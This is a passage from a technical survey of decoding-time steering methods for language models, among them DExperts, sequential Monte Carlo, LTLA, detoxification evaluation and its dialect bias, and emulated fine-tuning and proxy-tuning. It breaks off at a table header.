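At each token, DExperts therefore balances a higher average log-ratio against divergence from the base model, and α sets the weight on the log-ratio. Of all next-token distributions with the same average log-ratio, the one it samples from is the closest to the base model. The same is true of FUDGE, with the logarithm of the classifier's probability in place of the log-ratio and α = 1.

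The original form of contrastive decoding doesn't meet the condition because its weights, 1 and −1, add up to zero. The divergence terms then cancel, leaving only the average log-ratio, which is highest when all the probability is on the token with the highest log-ratio. This suits a method that searches for the highest-scoring text, but it doesn't define a spread of probabilities to sample from.

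The multipliers of 1.5 for PREADD and 24 for the one-sided rule also come from dividing by the total weight. Dekoninck and colleagues give the unsteered model a weight of 1 and the model with the toxic prompt a weight of −0.6 for PREADD or −0.96 for the one-sided rule. The totals are therefore 0.4 and 0.04, and dividing 0.6 by 0.4 gives 1.5, while dividing 0.96 by 0.04 gives 24. A weight of −0.99 would give a multiplier of 99.

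#### From tokens to whole texts

The derivation minimises a weighted sum for one token at a time. Chan and colleagues minimise the same kind of sum over complete texts, with positive weights, and get the global product. The two results can differ. In the two-token example, the filter minimises the weighted sum at each step but has a higher total than the global product.

Dekoninck and colleagues tested whether the weights have predictable effects on whole texts. They combined prompted versions of a chat model with a classifier, varied one weight at a time, and generated answers to 1,000 tasks. They used other classifiers to measure attributes such as formality, simplicity and cheerfulness. Each attribute became stronger as its weight grew, usually almost linearly. The exception was an emphasis on sport, which stayed weak until its relative weight passed 1 and then rose sharply. Perplexity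 never exceeded 6.2, compared with 4.8 for the worst of the prompted models alone. Token-by-token steering can therefore have predictable effects on whole texts even when it does not sample from the global product.

Drafting tokens with part of the formula and checking them with the rest saves time, as in the faster version of contrastive decoding. Let D(v) be the draft's probability for a token and E(v) its probability after adding another model. The method keeps the token with probability E(v)/D(v), or always if that ratio exceeds one, and otherwise draws a replacement from the tokens for which E(v) exceeds D(v). The output then follows the full formula's distribution exactly. For formulas with four prompted versions of Llama 2 13B, the time per token fell from 97 milliseconds to between 43 and 46. Stronger steering reduces the speedup because the method rejects more drafted tokens.

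### Truncation limits each token but not the whole text

DExperts and contrastive decoding protect fluency by choosing only from tokens that are sufficiently probable under the base model. This limits how unusual any single token can be, but unusual tokens can still accumulate over a passage.

Suppose that after a gloomy opening, the base model gives one hopeful token a probability of 0.1 at every step. A plausibility threshold of κ = 0.1 keeps every token that is at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one, so the hopeful token always remains a candidate. Strong steering can choose it every time. Over 20 tokens, the base model would do this with a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Steering can produce such a text on its first attempt, whereas rejection sampling would need about 10²⁰ attempts.

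Low probability alone doesn't make a text unusual. An ordinary 20-token text with a perplexity of 25 has a probability of about 10⁻²⁸ because there are so many possible texts. In the gloomy example, though, 10⁻²⁰ is the chance that the base model samples a hopeful continuation at every step, rather than the chance of one text among many similar ones.

A token with a base probability of at least 0.1 adds at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to the divergence, so twenty such tokens add at most 46 nats. Truncation thus limits the divergence per token, but the limit for the whole text grows with its length. Real text seldom reaches this limit because each hopeful token becomes part of the context. After a few of them, the base model may give hopeful words a high probability even without steering.

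Truncation excludes implausible tokens, and even without it, a token that is very unlikely under the base model needs a very large boost to become likely. Dekoninck and colleagues therefore introduce a "union" operator, which gives each token the higher of its probabilities under two models and then renormalises. This allows words that are likely under only one model, but it loses truncation's protection against implausible tokens.

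### Correcting the local product with sequential Monte Carlo

If the step totals cause the error, multiplying them back in removes it. The simplest way is importance sampling, which draws many texts from the local product, weights each by the product of its step totals, and picks one in proportion to the weights. In the two-token example, suppose that five of ten sampled texts start with A and five with B. Each A text has weight 0.9 and each B text has weight 0.1, for totals of 4.5 and 0.5. The A texts therefore get nine-tenths of the total weight, which is the correct share.

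The number of samples needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the divergence between the global product and the local one. Importance sampling also wastes work, because it finishes texts that were already hopeless after a few tokens. Sequential Monte Carlo uses the weights while the texts are still unfinished. Loula and colleagues start with ten empty texts of equal weight and repeat three steps:

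1. They extend each text by a token drawn from the local product.
2. They multiply its weight by the total from that step, and by the result of any slower check on the text so far.
3. If a few texts hold most of the weight, they draw ten new texts from the current ones in proportion to their weights. This duplicates promising texts and drops poor ones, and all ten then have equal weight again.

As the number of texts grows, the result approaches the global product. The method can use slow checks because it runs them only on the ten current texts, not on every token in the vocabulary.

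Loula and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3 models on tasks with strict formats. A grammar limited the tokens at each step, and a slower check tested for other errors, for instance by running an unfinished program. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and measure accuracy, except for molecules, where they measure similarity to drugs.

| Method | Stating a goal formally | Designing molecules | Python for data science | Database queries |
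|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Grammar only | 0.086 | 0.189 | not used | 0.559 |
| Grammar, with step totals | 0.083 | 0.228 | not used | 0.597 |
| Grammar and slow check, with step totals | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.346 | 0.618 |
| The same, with duplication of promising texts | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

Weighting by the step totals corrects the local product to the global one. With the grammar alone, this correction added about 0.04 to the scores for molecules and database queries and nothing for goals. Adding the slow check and duplicating promising texts raised scores much more. The check also uses information that the base model can't compute. In data science, for example, it ran each partial program on the task's test case to look for errors. These scores therefore don't show that the local product was the main problem. Loula and colleagues suggest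 that its error may be milder in these tasks than in ordinary prose.

They also estimated how close each method came to the global product, using one representative problem per task. Leaving out the step totals made the match significantly worse in all four problems.

#### Combining language models

Chan and colleagues applied sequential Monte Carlo to products of two language models, which are closer to DExperts than a grammar is. For each of three instruction-tuned models, they combined the model's predictions under two prompts, weighting the two equally, and generated ten texts at a time.

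They report expected accuracy, the share of probability on correct answers. When Phi-4 sorted words alphabetically, the local product scored 26.2 per cent, no higher than the better of the two prompts alone. Sequential Monte Carlo raised this to 28.5 per cent, though the two confidence intervals overlap slightly. Across five tasks and three models, the corrected product beat the better prompt in 8 of 15 cases. The largest gain was on school maths with Phi-4, from 15.4 to 33.1 per cent. On the same task, Qwen2.5's score fell from 84.8 to 77.2 per cent.

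Duplicating promising texts made almost no difference here, unlike in Loula and colleagues' experiments. When the prompts were combined by taking the lower of the two probabilities, Llama sorted words correctly 43.0 per cent of the time without duplication and 43.2 per cent with it. The improvement over the local product came mainly from the weights. Duplication probably helped more in Loula and colleagues' experiments because running an unfinished program can suddenly reveal that a text is hopeless, while a second prompt gives weaker signals along the way.

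The correction is slow. On a task that required a fixed data format, Llama took 0.33 seconds per answer with one prompt, 1.93 with the local product and 4.62 with sequential Monte Carlo.

Neither paper tests subtraction. Every factor in their experiments is a probability or a check with an upper limit, so no stray token can gain an enormous weight. With DExperts or contrastive decoding, an error in the log-ratio would also enter the global product. Sampling more accurately from that product would reproduce the error more faithfully.

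### Looking ahead with a simpler model

The alternative is to estimate, before choosing each token, the chance that the rest of the text will meet a condition. TRACE does this with a hidden Markov model, which moves through a sequence of hidden states and generates each token from the current state alone. Under this model, that chance depends only on the current state, and for suitable conditions a program can calculate it exactly by working backwards from the end of the text.

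This simplicity makes the hidden Markov model insensitive to context. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "they fired the coach after just one". Replacing "coach" with "employee" hardly changed the model's predictions, although "season" and "game" fit only the coach. The model retains information about earlier text only through its hidden state, so a model with 1,024 states can carry forward at most 10 bits.

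Their method, Learning to Look Ahead (LTLA), uses the base model to interpret the earlier text and the hidden Markov model to predict what follows. Before generation starts, it calculates a table of the chance of success from every hidden state. It then goes through these steps for each token:

1. The base model processes the text so far, as it would anyway. A small added layer turns its internal representation into probabilities for the hidden states.
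2. One update of the hidden Markov model shows how each possible next token would change these probabilities.
3. LTLA combines the results with the table to estimate the chance of success after each token.
4. It multiplies the base model's token probabilities by these estimates and renormalises.

The base model runs only once per token, and the table stays valid because the hidden Markov model never changes. The same hidden Markov model works for many conditions, whereas FUDGE needs a new classifier for each. The limit on information still applies, but the added layer can select the most useful state for the context.

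With GPT-2 Large as the base model, LTLA predicted continuations with 10 to 15 per cent lower perplexity than an ordinary hidden Markov model. For the next token alone, the improvement was 60 per cent. The benefit is largest over the first few tokens, where the earlier text matters most.

Yidou-Weng and colleagues then tested the method on CommonGen, in which a model must write a sentence containing a given set of words. BLEU, here on a scale from 0 to 1, measures overlap with human-written sentences.

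| Method | Sentences meeting the constraint | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | 47.0% | 0.246 |
| A*esque, a search method | 98.8% | 0.282 |
| Ordinary hidden Markov model | 100% | 0.290 |
| LTLA | 100% | 0.321 |

The 100 per cent scores are weak evidence of the lookahead's quality. A separate program tracks which words are still missing, and any token that makes success impossible gets a probability of zero. The text would therefore satisfy the constraint even with a poor estimate of the future, just as the last-token filter always produces safe texts. The higher BLEU score is better evidence, because it suggests that more accurate lookahead leads to more natural sentences. However, Yidou-Weng and colleagues used beam search for this test, so the test doesn't measure how closely LTLA's samples match the conditional distribution.

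LTLA also reduced toxicity in GPT-2 Large, taking 1.14 times as long as the base model alone. Yidou-Weng and colleagues put GeDi and DExperts at two to three times the base model's time. LTLA writes a single text, while sequential Monte Carlo maintains several, but LTLA is only as accurate as its simplified model of the text to come. Sequential Monte Carlo gets closer to the global product as it maintains more texts, whereas reducing LTLA's errors requires training a better model. The two methods could work together, with LTLA proposing tokens and sequential Monte Carlo's weights correcting its mistakes.

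## How well the detoxification results hold up

LTLA's published results are far better than those of the methods from 2020 and 2021. In the full results table of Yidou-Weng and colleagues, the toxicity probability is 0.015 for LTLA and 0.128 for DExperts. But the same table lists 0.254 for unsteered GPT-2 Large, 0.518 for PPLM and 0.360 for a model trained further on harmless text, which would mean that two methods meant to reduce toxicity increased it. In 2021, Liu and colleagues had measured 0.520 for the same unsteered model.

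### Toxicity scores from different years

The table mixes old and new measurements. Its baseline figures also appear in an earlier paper on TRACE by Weng and colleagues, who state that they copied the figures for DExperts, GeDi, PPLM and further training from Liu and colleagues. They do not list unsteered GPT-2 among the copied results.

Perspective API changed in the meantime. *Goodtriever* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) used the API to rescore existing texts from PPLM, GeDi and the further-trained model, but reran DExperts. The table compares toxicity probabilities for GPT-2 Large.

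| Method | DExperts paper, 2021 | LTLA's table, 2026 | *Goodtriever*, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.520 | 0.254 | 0.25 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 0.518 | 0.24 |
| Further training on harmless text | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.09 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.217 | 0.06 |
| DExperts, large experts | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0.02 |
| LTLA | not tested | 0.015 | not tested |

The rescored texts had not changed, so their lower scores must come from the classifier. Results for unsteered GPT-2 support this. Its toxicity probability had halved, although its perplexity was 25.45 in 2021 and 25.57 in LTLA's table, which suggests the model was writing much the same text.

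With the 2023 scores, LTLA gets 0.015 against 0.02 for DExperts, down from a lead of more than eightfold. That gap is too small to rank two methods that different researchers scored in different years. TRACE's lead over GeDi also narrows, because GeDi's score drops from 0.217 to 0.06 while TRACE's stays at 0.016. This weakens the evidence that good lookahead makes up for TRACE's crude classifier. In the LTLA paper, Yidou-Weng and colleagues also label the scores 0.254 and 0.015 inconsistently, as toxicity probabilities in the full table, average toxicity in the introduction and maximum toxicity later on.

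The 2021 methods rank in the same order on the new scores as on the old ones, and the better methods now look more effective. DExperts cut toxicity probability by 75 per cent on the old scores and 92 per cent on the new ones, while the reduction from further training rose from 31 to 64 per cent.

Some of the drift corrected old mistakes. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the prompts of RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, and the number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. A prompt introducing Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and one about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Only 232 prompts rose from below the threshold to above it. The 2021 figure of 0.520 for GPT-2 therefore probably included a good deal of harmless text scored as toxic.

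Scores can also change within months. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the toxicity results of HELM, a public benchmark then about six months old, one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place out of 37. The API's maintainers had said they could not announce every update. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish their generated texts with the date of scoring, and to rescore all the texts in a comparison at the same time. Researchers will no longer be able to rescore texts with the API after it closes at the end of 2026.

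### Classifier scores and human judgement

Even if the classifier stays the same, a lower score may not mean that readers find the text less toxic. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) compared classifier scores with human judgments, using a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. It tested PPLM, training-data filtering, which removed documents that scored above 0.05 for toxicity, and output filtering. The output filter generated up to four continuations and kept the first that a separate classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none passed. The table gives toxicity probabilities from Perspective API.

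| Method | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| PPLM | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Filtered training data | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Output filter | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| All three together | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The output filter is rejection sampling with a limit of four attempts, and it beat both of the more elaborate methods. This fits the calculation that removing a fault found in a few per cent of texts requires very little change to the distribution. The DExperts experiments did not test such a filter. Running a base model with two experts of the same size takes about as much computation as generating three ordinary continuations, so a filter that picks from three would be a fair comparison.

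Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per method. They included many continuations with high classifier toxicity scores and weighted the ratings to correct for this oversampling. On average, methods with lower classifier scores also had lower human toxicity ratings, so the reductions were real. But after strong detoxification, raters often disagreed with the classifier about the texts that still scored high.

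As toxic text becomes rarer, false alarms should make up a larger share of the texts a classifier flags. Suppose that 3 per cent of a model's texts are toxic and that the classifier catches them all, but also flags harmless texts that make up 0.5 per cent of the total. One flag in seven is then a mistake. If steering removes 95 per cent of the toxic texts but leaves the false alarms, more than three flags in four are mistakes. A further drop in the score may then only mean that the model has learned to avoid harmless phrases that trigger the classifier. This is another reason not to read much into the difference between toxicity probabilities of 0.02 and 0.015.

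TRACE and LTLA are especially vulnerable to this problem because their toxicity classifiers are trained on scores from Perspective API, which is also used to evaluate the results. DExperts and GeDi are trained on human labels instead.

Welbl and colleagues also found faults in the standard test. Twenty tokens can be too few to judge whether a text is toxic, and the cut-off can split a word and leave a fragment that looks like a swearword. The classifier learned from online comments, not from text written by language models. Its score estimates how likely a text is to be toxic rather than how severe the toxicity is, so a text that scores 0.7 is not necessarily worse than one that scores 0.5. Human ratings aren't a perfectly firm standard either, since agreement among raters of the unsteered model's texts was 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

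### Harm to minority dialects and groups

Detoxification suppresses some harmless text, including the ordinary language of particular groups. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested this on GPT-2 Medium with PPLM, GeDi, further training on harmless comments, and a filter that kept the least toxic of ten continuations.

"Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices" measured the perplexity of human-written text under the steered model, which is how improbable the text is under that model. The detoxification papers instead measured the perplexity of the steered text under a reference model. The human-written text consisted of harmless tweets in African-American English, versions of the same tweets in what the paper calls White-aligned English, and 1,000 harmless tweets containing words for minority identities,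 such as "gay" or "Muslim".

Detoxification raised perplexity on all three sets, but by different amounts. With PPLM, it rose by a factor of 2.1 on White-aligned English and 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minorities. For GeDi, Xu and colleagues had to lower the exponent ω from its usual 30 to 0.3, because 30 made perplexity almost infinite. They then varied ω to see how the gap between the dialects changed. Unsteered GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English, and strong steering raised that ratio to almost 400.

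Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, which makes this figure look dramatic, but the underlying change is still large. The rise in the ratio from 3 to 400 means that steering increased the loss on the African-American tweets by about 4.9 nats per token more than on the others. Their tokens became about 130 times less likely, on a geometric average, relative to those in the other dialect.

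Human judgements showed the same pattern. Xu and colleagues took the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect as prompts, and three crowd workers compared each steered continuation with one from unsteered GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but the filter helped least because GPT-2 seldom wrote anything harmless after a toxic opening, even in ten attempts. Quality fell for both dialects, but further for African-American English, most of all in staying on topic. Workers judged GeDi's continuation more on topic than GPT-2's only half as often after prompts in African-American English as after those in White-aligned English. GeDi continued one African-American English prompt with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

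#### Why the bias gets into the steering

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. Abusive comments also frequently target minorities, so words for these groups occur more often in toxic text. A model trained on the labels learns to associate both the dialect and these words with toxicity.

Contrasting two models can't remove the association between toxicity and dialect or identity words. GeDi and DExperts cancel what the toxic and non-toxic comments have in common, but these words are more common in the toxic comments. Suppose a dialect word that isn't abusive is twice as likely under the toxic model as under the non-toxic one. With α = 2, DExperts cuts its odds against a neutral word to a quarter. A sentence with five such words becomes about a thousand times less likely.

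Xu and colleagues didn't test DExperts, but its experts learned from the same collection of comments, so it probably has the same bias. The proposed cause is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from earlier studies of the labels, as Xu and colleagues didn't correct the labels and repeat the experiment. They acknowledge that some of the general loss of quality probably comes from applying models of online comments to tweets. This mismatch could also be worse for one dialect than for the other.

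Welbl and colleagues found the same kind of harm with their larger model. Detoxification made the model worse at predicting text in general, and the decline was greater for text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects.

### The 2026 replication of DExperts

In May 2026, Surana and colleagues published a new test of DExperts on GPT-2 Small, using the small expert and anti-expert that Liu and colleagues had released. They generated one 20-token continuation for each prompt from RealToxicityPrompts. Perspective API scored 4.2 per cent of the unsteered continuations as toxic and none of the steered ones.

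This agrees with the earlier evidence that DExperts works, but "none" is hard to interpret because Surana and colleagues don't report how many continuations they generated. If all of 100 continuations are harmless, the true rate of toxic ones could still be as high as 3 per cent. With 1,000 harmless continuations, the limit is 0.3 per cent. (Both limits are at 95 per cent confidence.)

A clean result is also much easier to get with one continuation per prompt than with the usual 25. If every prompt carries the same risk, the 2023 toxicity probability of 0.02 for DExperts means that about 0.08 per cent of single continuations are toxic. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 would have a 45 per cent chance of containing no toxic text, so a method that still fails occasionally could get the perfect score.

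The steered and unsteered runs may also have differed in more than the use of experts. Surana and colleagues say they used identical settings, but they list a repetition penalty of 1.2 only for the steered runs. Such a penalty could lower toxicity by itself, for example by breaking up a repeated insult. They also reduced α from 2 to 1.5 because the steered text was repetitive. They report no measure of fluency or variety, so it is unclear how well these changes worked.

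#### Hateful text without slurs

Surana and colleagues then used prompts from ToxiGen, a set of 274,000 machine-written statements, many of which express prejudice against minorities without using slurs. They found that 98.5 per cent of the steered continuations were safe. They interpret the drop from 100 per cent as a weakness of DExperts against implicit hate.

The experiment can't show how much DExperts reduced toxicity, because the paper reports no unsteered GPT-2 run on the same prompts. DExperts would have removed most of the toxic text if unsteered GPT-2 produced it after 10 per cent of the prompts, but none if the unsteered rate was 1.5 per cent. The continuations were also 30 tokens long instead of 20, which made toxic text more likely to appear.

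A safety rate of 98.5 per cent would look worse in the usual test, which counts the prompts that produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. If every prompt carried the same risk, 31 per cent of them would do so. The true share may be higher because Perspective API can miss prejudice in polite language, as Surana and colleagues acknowledge.

#### Running time

Steering raised the average time per continuation from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds. Running three models of equal size should take about three times as long as running one, and Liu and colleagues measured less than a fourfold increase, so much of the tenfold slowdown probably comes from the implementation.

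On ToxiGen, the average time rose to 3.2 seconds. Writing 30 tokens instead of 20 would by itself raise the time from 2.0 to about 3.0 seconds. Surana and colleagues suggest that the method does more computation on difficult prompts, but DExperts does the same arithmetic for every token and never searches for a safer one.

### Perplexity as a measure of fluency

Unlike the toxicity scores, perplexity comes from a fixed reference model, GPT-2 XL, which gives the same text the same score today as in 2021. LTLA's table can therefore be used to compare fluency, even though its toxicity figures don't match. LTLA raised GPT-2 Large's perplexity by about 17 per cent, to 29.81, compared with about 27 per cent for DExperts with large experts.

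Comparisons are unreliable when the reference model, the prompts or the sampling method differ. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) scored continuations from several models twice, first with a larger model from each one's own family and then with Qwen3-14B for all of them.

| Model that wrote the text | Perplexity under Qwen3-14B | Perplexity under a model of the same family |
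|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.09 | 4.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.46 | 3.54 |
| GPT-2 Large | 5.07 | 4.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.31 | 3.36 |

Llama seems less fluent than Qwen in the first column and more fluent in the second. A reference model assigns lower perplexity to text from its own family, partly because models in a family share training data and a vocabulary. GPT-2 Large's perplexity of 4.13 is far below the 25 in the DExperts experiments, mainly because Saglam and Kalogerias sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding, and used different prompts.

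Text can be monotonous and have low perplexity without looping. Weng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. The tuned model's perplexity was 21.59, lower than that of unsteered GPT-2, but the share of distinct triples fell from 0.86 to 0.78. The entropy of its continuations, which measures how unpredictable they are, fell from 52.1 to 39.5, whereas TRACE kept entropy at 52.5.

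GPT-2 Medium's perplexity is about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. GPT-2 XL probably has a similar bias, so a steered model that avoids the dialect could get a better perplexity score from it. The harm that Xu and colleagues found could therefore improve both of the usual measures, toxicity and perplexity.

### Comparisons on newer models

Newer base models still produce toxic text, but few experiments compare the main methods on them under equal conditions. Weng and colleagues tested TRACE on Gemma-2B and scored the baselines themselves. Toxicity probability, as measured by Perspective API, fell from 0.23 to 0.06 with DPO and to 0.02 with TRACE. When GPT-4o-mini rated the texts from 1 (toxic) to 5 (non-toxic), DPO and TRACE scored almost the same, 4.65 and 4.69, against 4.39 for the unsteered model. TRACE's larger lead on Perspective API may be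 partly because it was trained on that API's scores.

*Goodtriever* gives the best evidence that the DExperts formula itself carries over to other models. Pozzobon and colleagues replaced the two fine-tuned experts with two collections of comments, one toxic and one harmless. At each step, their system finds the passages in each collection that most resemble the text so far and turns the tokens that followed them into a probability distribution. The DExperts formula then combines the two distributions with the base model's. The method lowered average maximum toxicity for every model they tried from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, up to 6.9 billion parameters, although OPT needed its own settings. With GPT-2 Large, it took 43 per cent less time than DExperts.

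The original DExperts did badly in a harder test. Saglam and Kalogerias ran it on GPT-2 Large with the 1,199 most challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, generating three continuations per prompt at a temperature of 0.1. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation was 64 per cent without steering, 56 per cent with DExperts and 25 per cent with GeDi. But GeDi had a higher perplexity, at 7.46 against 4.18 for DExperts.

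Truncation may explain why DExperts had so little effect. In the loops that near-greedy decoding tends to produce, GPT-2 often gives the next token a probability above 0.9, and truncation then leaves DExperts no other token to steer toward. GeDi's filter doesn't have this limit. The result is therefore better evidence of how DExperts performs at low temperatures than of how it performs under ordinary sampling.

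Saglam and Kalogerias also tested three methods on both GPT-2 and newer models. RAD uses a trained reward model to adjust the scores of candidate tokens, much as FUDGE uses its classifier. SASA adjusts them according to whether the base model's internal representation lies on the toxic or the non-toxic side of a learned boundary. Their own method, TIDE, changes the vectors that represent the prompt instead of the output scores. It makes small random changes to these vectors, checks with Perspective API which changes lead to less toxic continuations, and moves the vectors in that direction. The table shows the share of the challenging prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25, at a temperature of 1. The RAD and SASA figures are for the strongest setting tested.

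| Method | GPT-2 Large | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 99.1% | 63.7% |
| SASA | 44.3% | 59.5% |
| RAD | 22.6% | 49.2% |
| TIDE | 0% | 0% |

With the same nominal steering strength, RAD removed more than three-quarters of the failures on GPT-2 but less than a quarter on Qwen3. A setting that works on one model can be far too weak on another. RAD's perplexity on Qwen3 was still below that of the unsteered model, so stronger steering might have helped.

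TIDE's zeros are less impressive than they look, because it queries the same API used to evaluate it and stops once the score falls below 0.5. Saglam and Kalogerias checked the low-temperature texts with a different classifier, Detoxify, and compared TIDE with RAD at settings that gave similar perplexity. The average maximum toxicity was 0.123 for TIDE and 0.127 for RAD on Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.114 against 0.121 on GPT-2 Large. TIDE had a clear lead only on Qwen3 (0.091 against 0.237), with a smaller one on Gemma 2 (0.112 against 0.145). It was also slower, at about 9 seconds per prompt on Llama against 1 second for RAD. The comparison omits the simplest way to use a toxicity scorer, which is to generate several ordinary continuations and keep the least toxic.

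DExperts and GeDi are missing from the results for Llama, Qwen and Gemma because their published versions depend on components made for GPT-2. To steer a newer model with DExperts, someone would have to train an expert and an anti-expert that share the model's vocabulary.

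## From attribute experts to the effect of fine-tuning

DExperts changed one attribute at a time, and small experts were enough. Instruction tuning changes many things at once. A tuned model answers a question instead of continuing it, sets out its reasoning, refuses some requests and stops when it has finished. To see whether the same formula can carry all of this, researchers have used a small model after tuning as the expert and the same model before tuning as the anti-expert. The large base model's score for token v becomes

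log P_large(v) + α [log P_tuned(v) − log P_untuned(v)],

where the last two probabilities come from the small pair. A result about training with rewards gives a reason to expect this to work.

### The log-ratio as a reward

Developers often finish a chatbot's training with reinforcement learning. The model writes texts, a reward function r(x) scores each text x, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that if reward were all that counted, the ideal model would write the single highest-scoring text every time. Developers therefore add a penalty for leaving the base model, and training maximises

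(average of r(x)) − β KL(P_tuned ‖ P_base).

The divergence covers whole texts, and β sets the price of moving away from the base model. The best possible result is

P*(x) = P_base(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Solving the last equation for the reward gives

r(x) = β log(P*(x) / P_base(x)) + β log Z.

Substituting this into the training objective gives β log Z − β KL(P_tuned ‖ P*). The first term is fixed, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when the tuned model equals P*.

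P* is a global product that includes several of the earlier targets as special cases. If r(x) is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, P* is the base model conditioned on inoffensive text, which is what FUDGE tries to sample from. Lowering β to 1/30 raises that probability to the power of 30, as GeDi does before its length normalisation. Korbak and colleagues conclude that training and decoding-time steering are two ways of approximating the same kind of target, and that choosing a bad target is a separate failure from approximating a good one badly. They acknowledge that their account doesn't explain some experimental regularities, such as why reward grows roughly with the square root of the divergence.

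The equation for r(x) also works in reverse. For any tuned model and its base, the log-ratio of their probabilities is a reward for which the tuned model is the ideal result. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues call this an implicit reward in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023), and note that it exists even if the developers trained only on example answers, without a reward.

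Because this is true of every tuned model, it can't show what the developers wanted or whether training achieved it. It becomes testable when someone applies the reward from a small pair to a larger base model. With the log-ratio as the reward, the steering strength α equals 1/β, so raising α from 1 to 2 halves the penalty for diverging from the large base model.

### Where the per-token log-ratio falls short

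The ideal result weights whole texts, but the formula renormalises at every token. This makes no difference when the small pair steers its own base model at α = 1, because multiplying the untuned probabilities by the ratio of tuned to untuned gives the tuned probabilities, which already sum to one. With a larger base model, the method samples from a product normalised at each token, which Mitchell and colleagues describe as an approximation to the product normalised over whole texts.

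A less obvious problem is that a token's log-ratio depends on what the small model would write next. In an ideally tuned model, the ratio for a token is the average of exp(r/β) over the small base model's continuations after that token, divided by the same average over continuations from just before it. A token therefore gains probability if the small model's continuations after it tend to score well, even if the large model's would not.

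Suppose that a small and a large base model each start half of their solutions with algebra and half with a guess. The small model is right 10 per cent of the time when it starts with algebra and 20 per cent when it starts with a guess. The large model is right 80 per cent of the time with algebra and 20 per cent with a guess. Conditioning the small model on correct answers makes it start with algebra only a third of the time, which is sensible because it does better by guessing. Adding the log-ratio between the conditioned and original small models to the large model's scores makes the large model also start with algebra only a third of the time. If nothing later in the solution changes, the large model's success rate falls from 50 to 40 per cent.

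This example is invented, but it suggests that a preference for polite openings should transfer well, because it doesn't depend on ability, while a choice of method in mathematics may transfer badly.

### Emulated fine-tuning

Mitchell and colleagues call the formula emulated fine-tuning. They illustrate it with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model favours places as answers but doesn't single out the correct one. The small untuned model gives high probability to his year of birth as well as to two cities. The ratio of the tuned model's probabilities to the untuned model's therefore favours places over years, and the large base model supplies the right city.

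"An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models" tests emulated fine-tuning on three families of models. The small base model and its fine-tuned version had 7 billion parameters in every family, while the large base model had 70 billion for Llama 2, 180 billion for Falcon and 65 billion for the first Llama. The prompts were 256 everyday requests to an assistant and 256 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. GPT-4 counted factual errors and, as a measure of helpfulness, estimated how likely a critical user was to be satisfied.

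Steering the large base model with the small pair closed nearly 70 per cent of the gap in factual accuracy between the small tuned model and the large tuned model. Helpfulness improved less. Steering a small base model with a large pair mostly improved helpfulness. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that knowledge comes mainly from the scale of pretraining, and that the scale of fine-tuning matters more for doing what the user asked.

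The accuracy figure relies on GPT-4 to check facts. GPT-4 and human annotators agreed on whether an answer contained any error in only 61 per cent of 100 answers. Mitchell and colleagues examined 30 disagreements closely and sided with GPT-4 in 77 per cent of them, so the human labels may be less reliable than GPT-4's.

Sampling from the whole vocabulary might have let stray tokens through. But limiting the correction to tokens in the small tuned model's nucleus (p = 0.95) barely changed the number of factual errors per prompt, from 0.300 to 0.289, and stricter limits raised it to about 0.35. A model and its fine-tuned copy probably assign similarly low probabilities to absurd tokens, so the ratio of those probabilities is rarely extreme.

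Log-ratios from different pairs can also be mixed. Mitchell and colleagues tuned one 7-billion-parameter model to be helpful and another to be harmless, and weighted the two log-ratios against each other. Changing the weights smoothly traded helpfulness for harmlessness, with no further training. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter base model with the 70-billion-parameter one improved this trade-off.

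### Proxy-tuning

Liu had led the work on DExperts. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024), Liu, Han and colleagues compared the same formula with direct tuning on standard benchmarks. They call the method proxy-tuning and usually leave α at 1. The small pair was Llama 2 7B with and without chat tuning, and the prompts contained no worked examples. The table gives percentages for the 70-billion-parameter model.

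| Task | Small tuned model | Large base model | Proxy-tuned | Large tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
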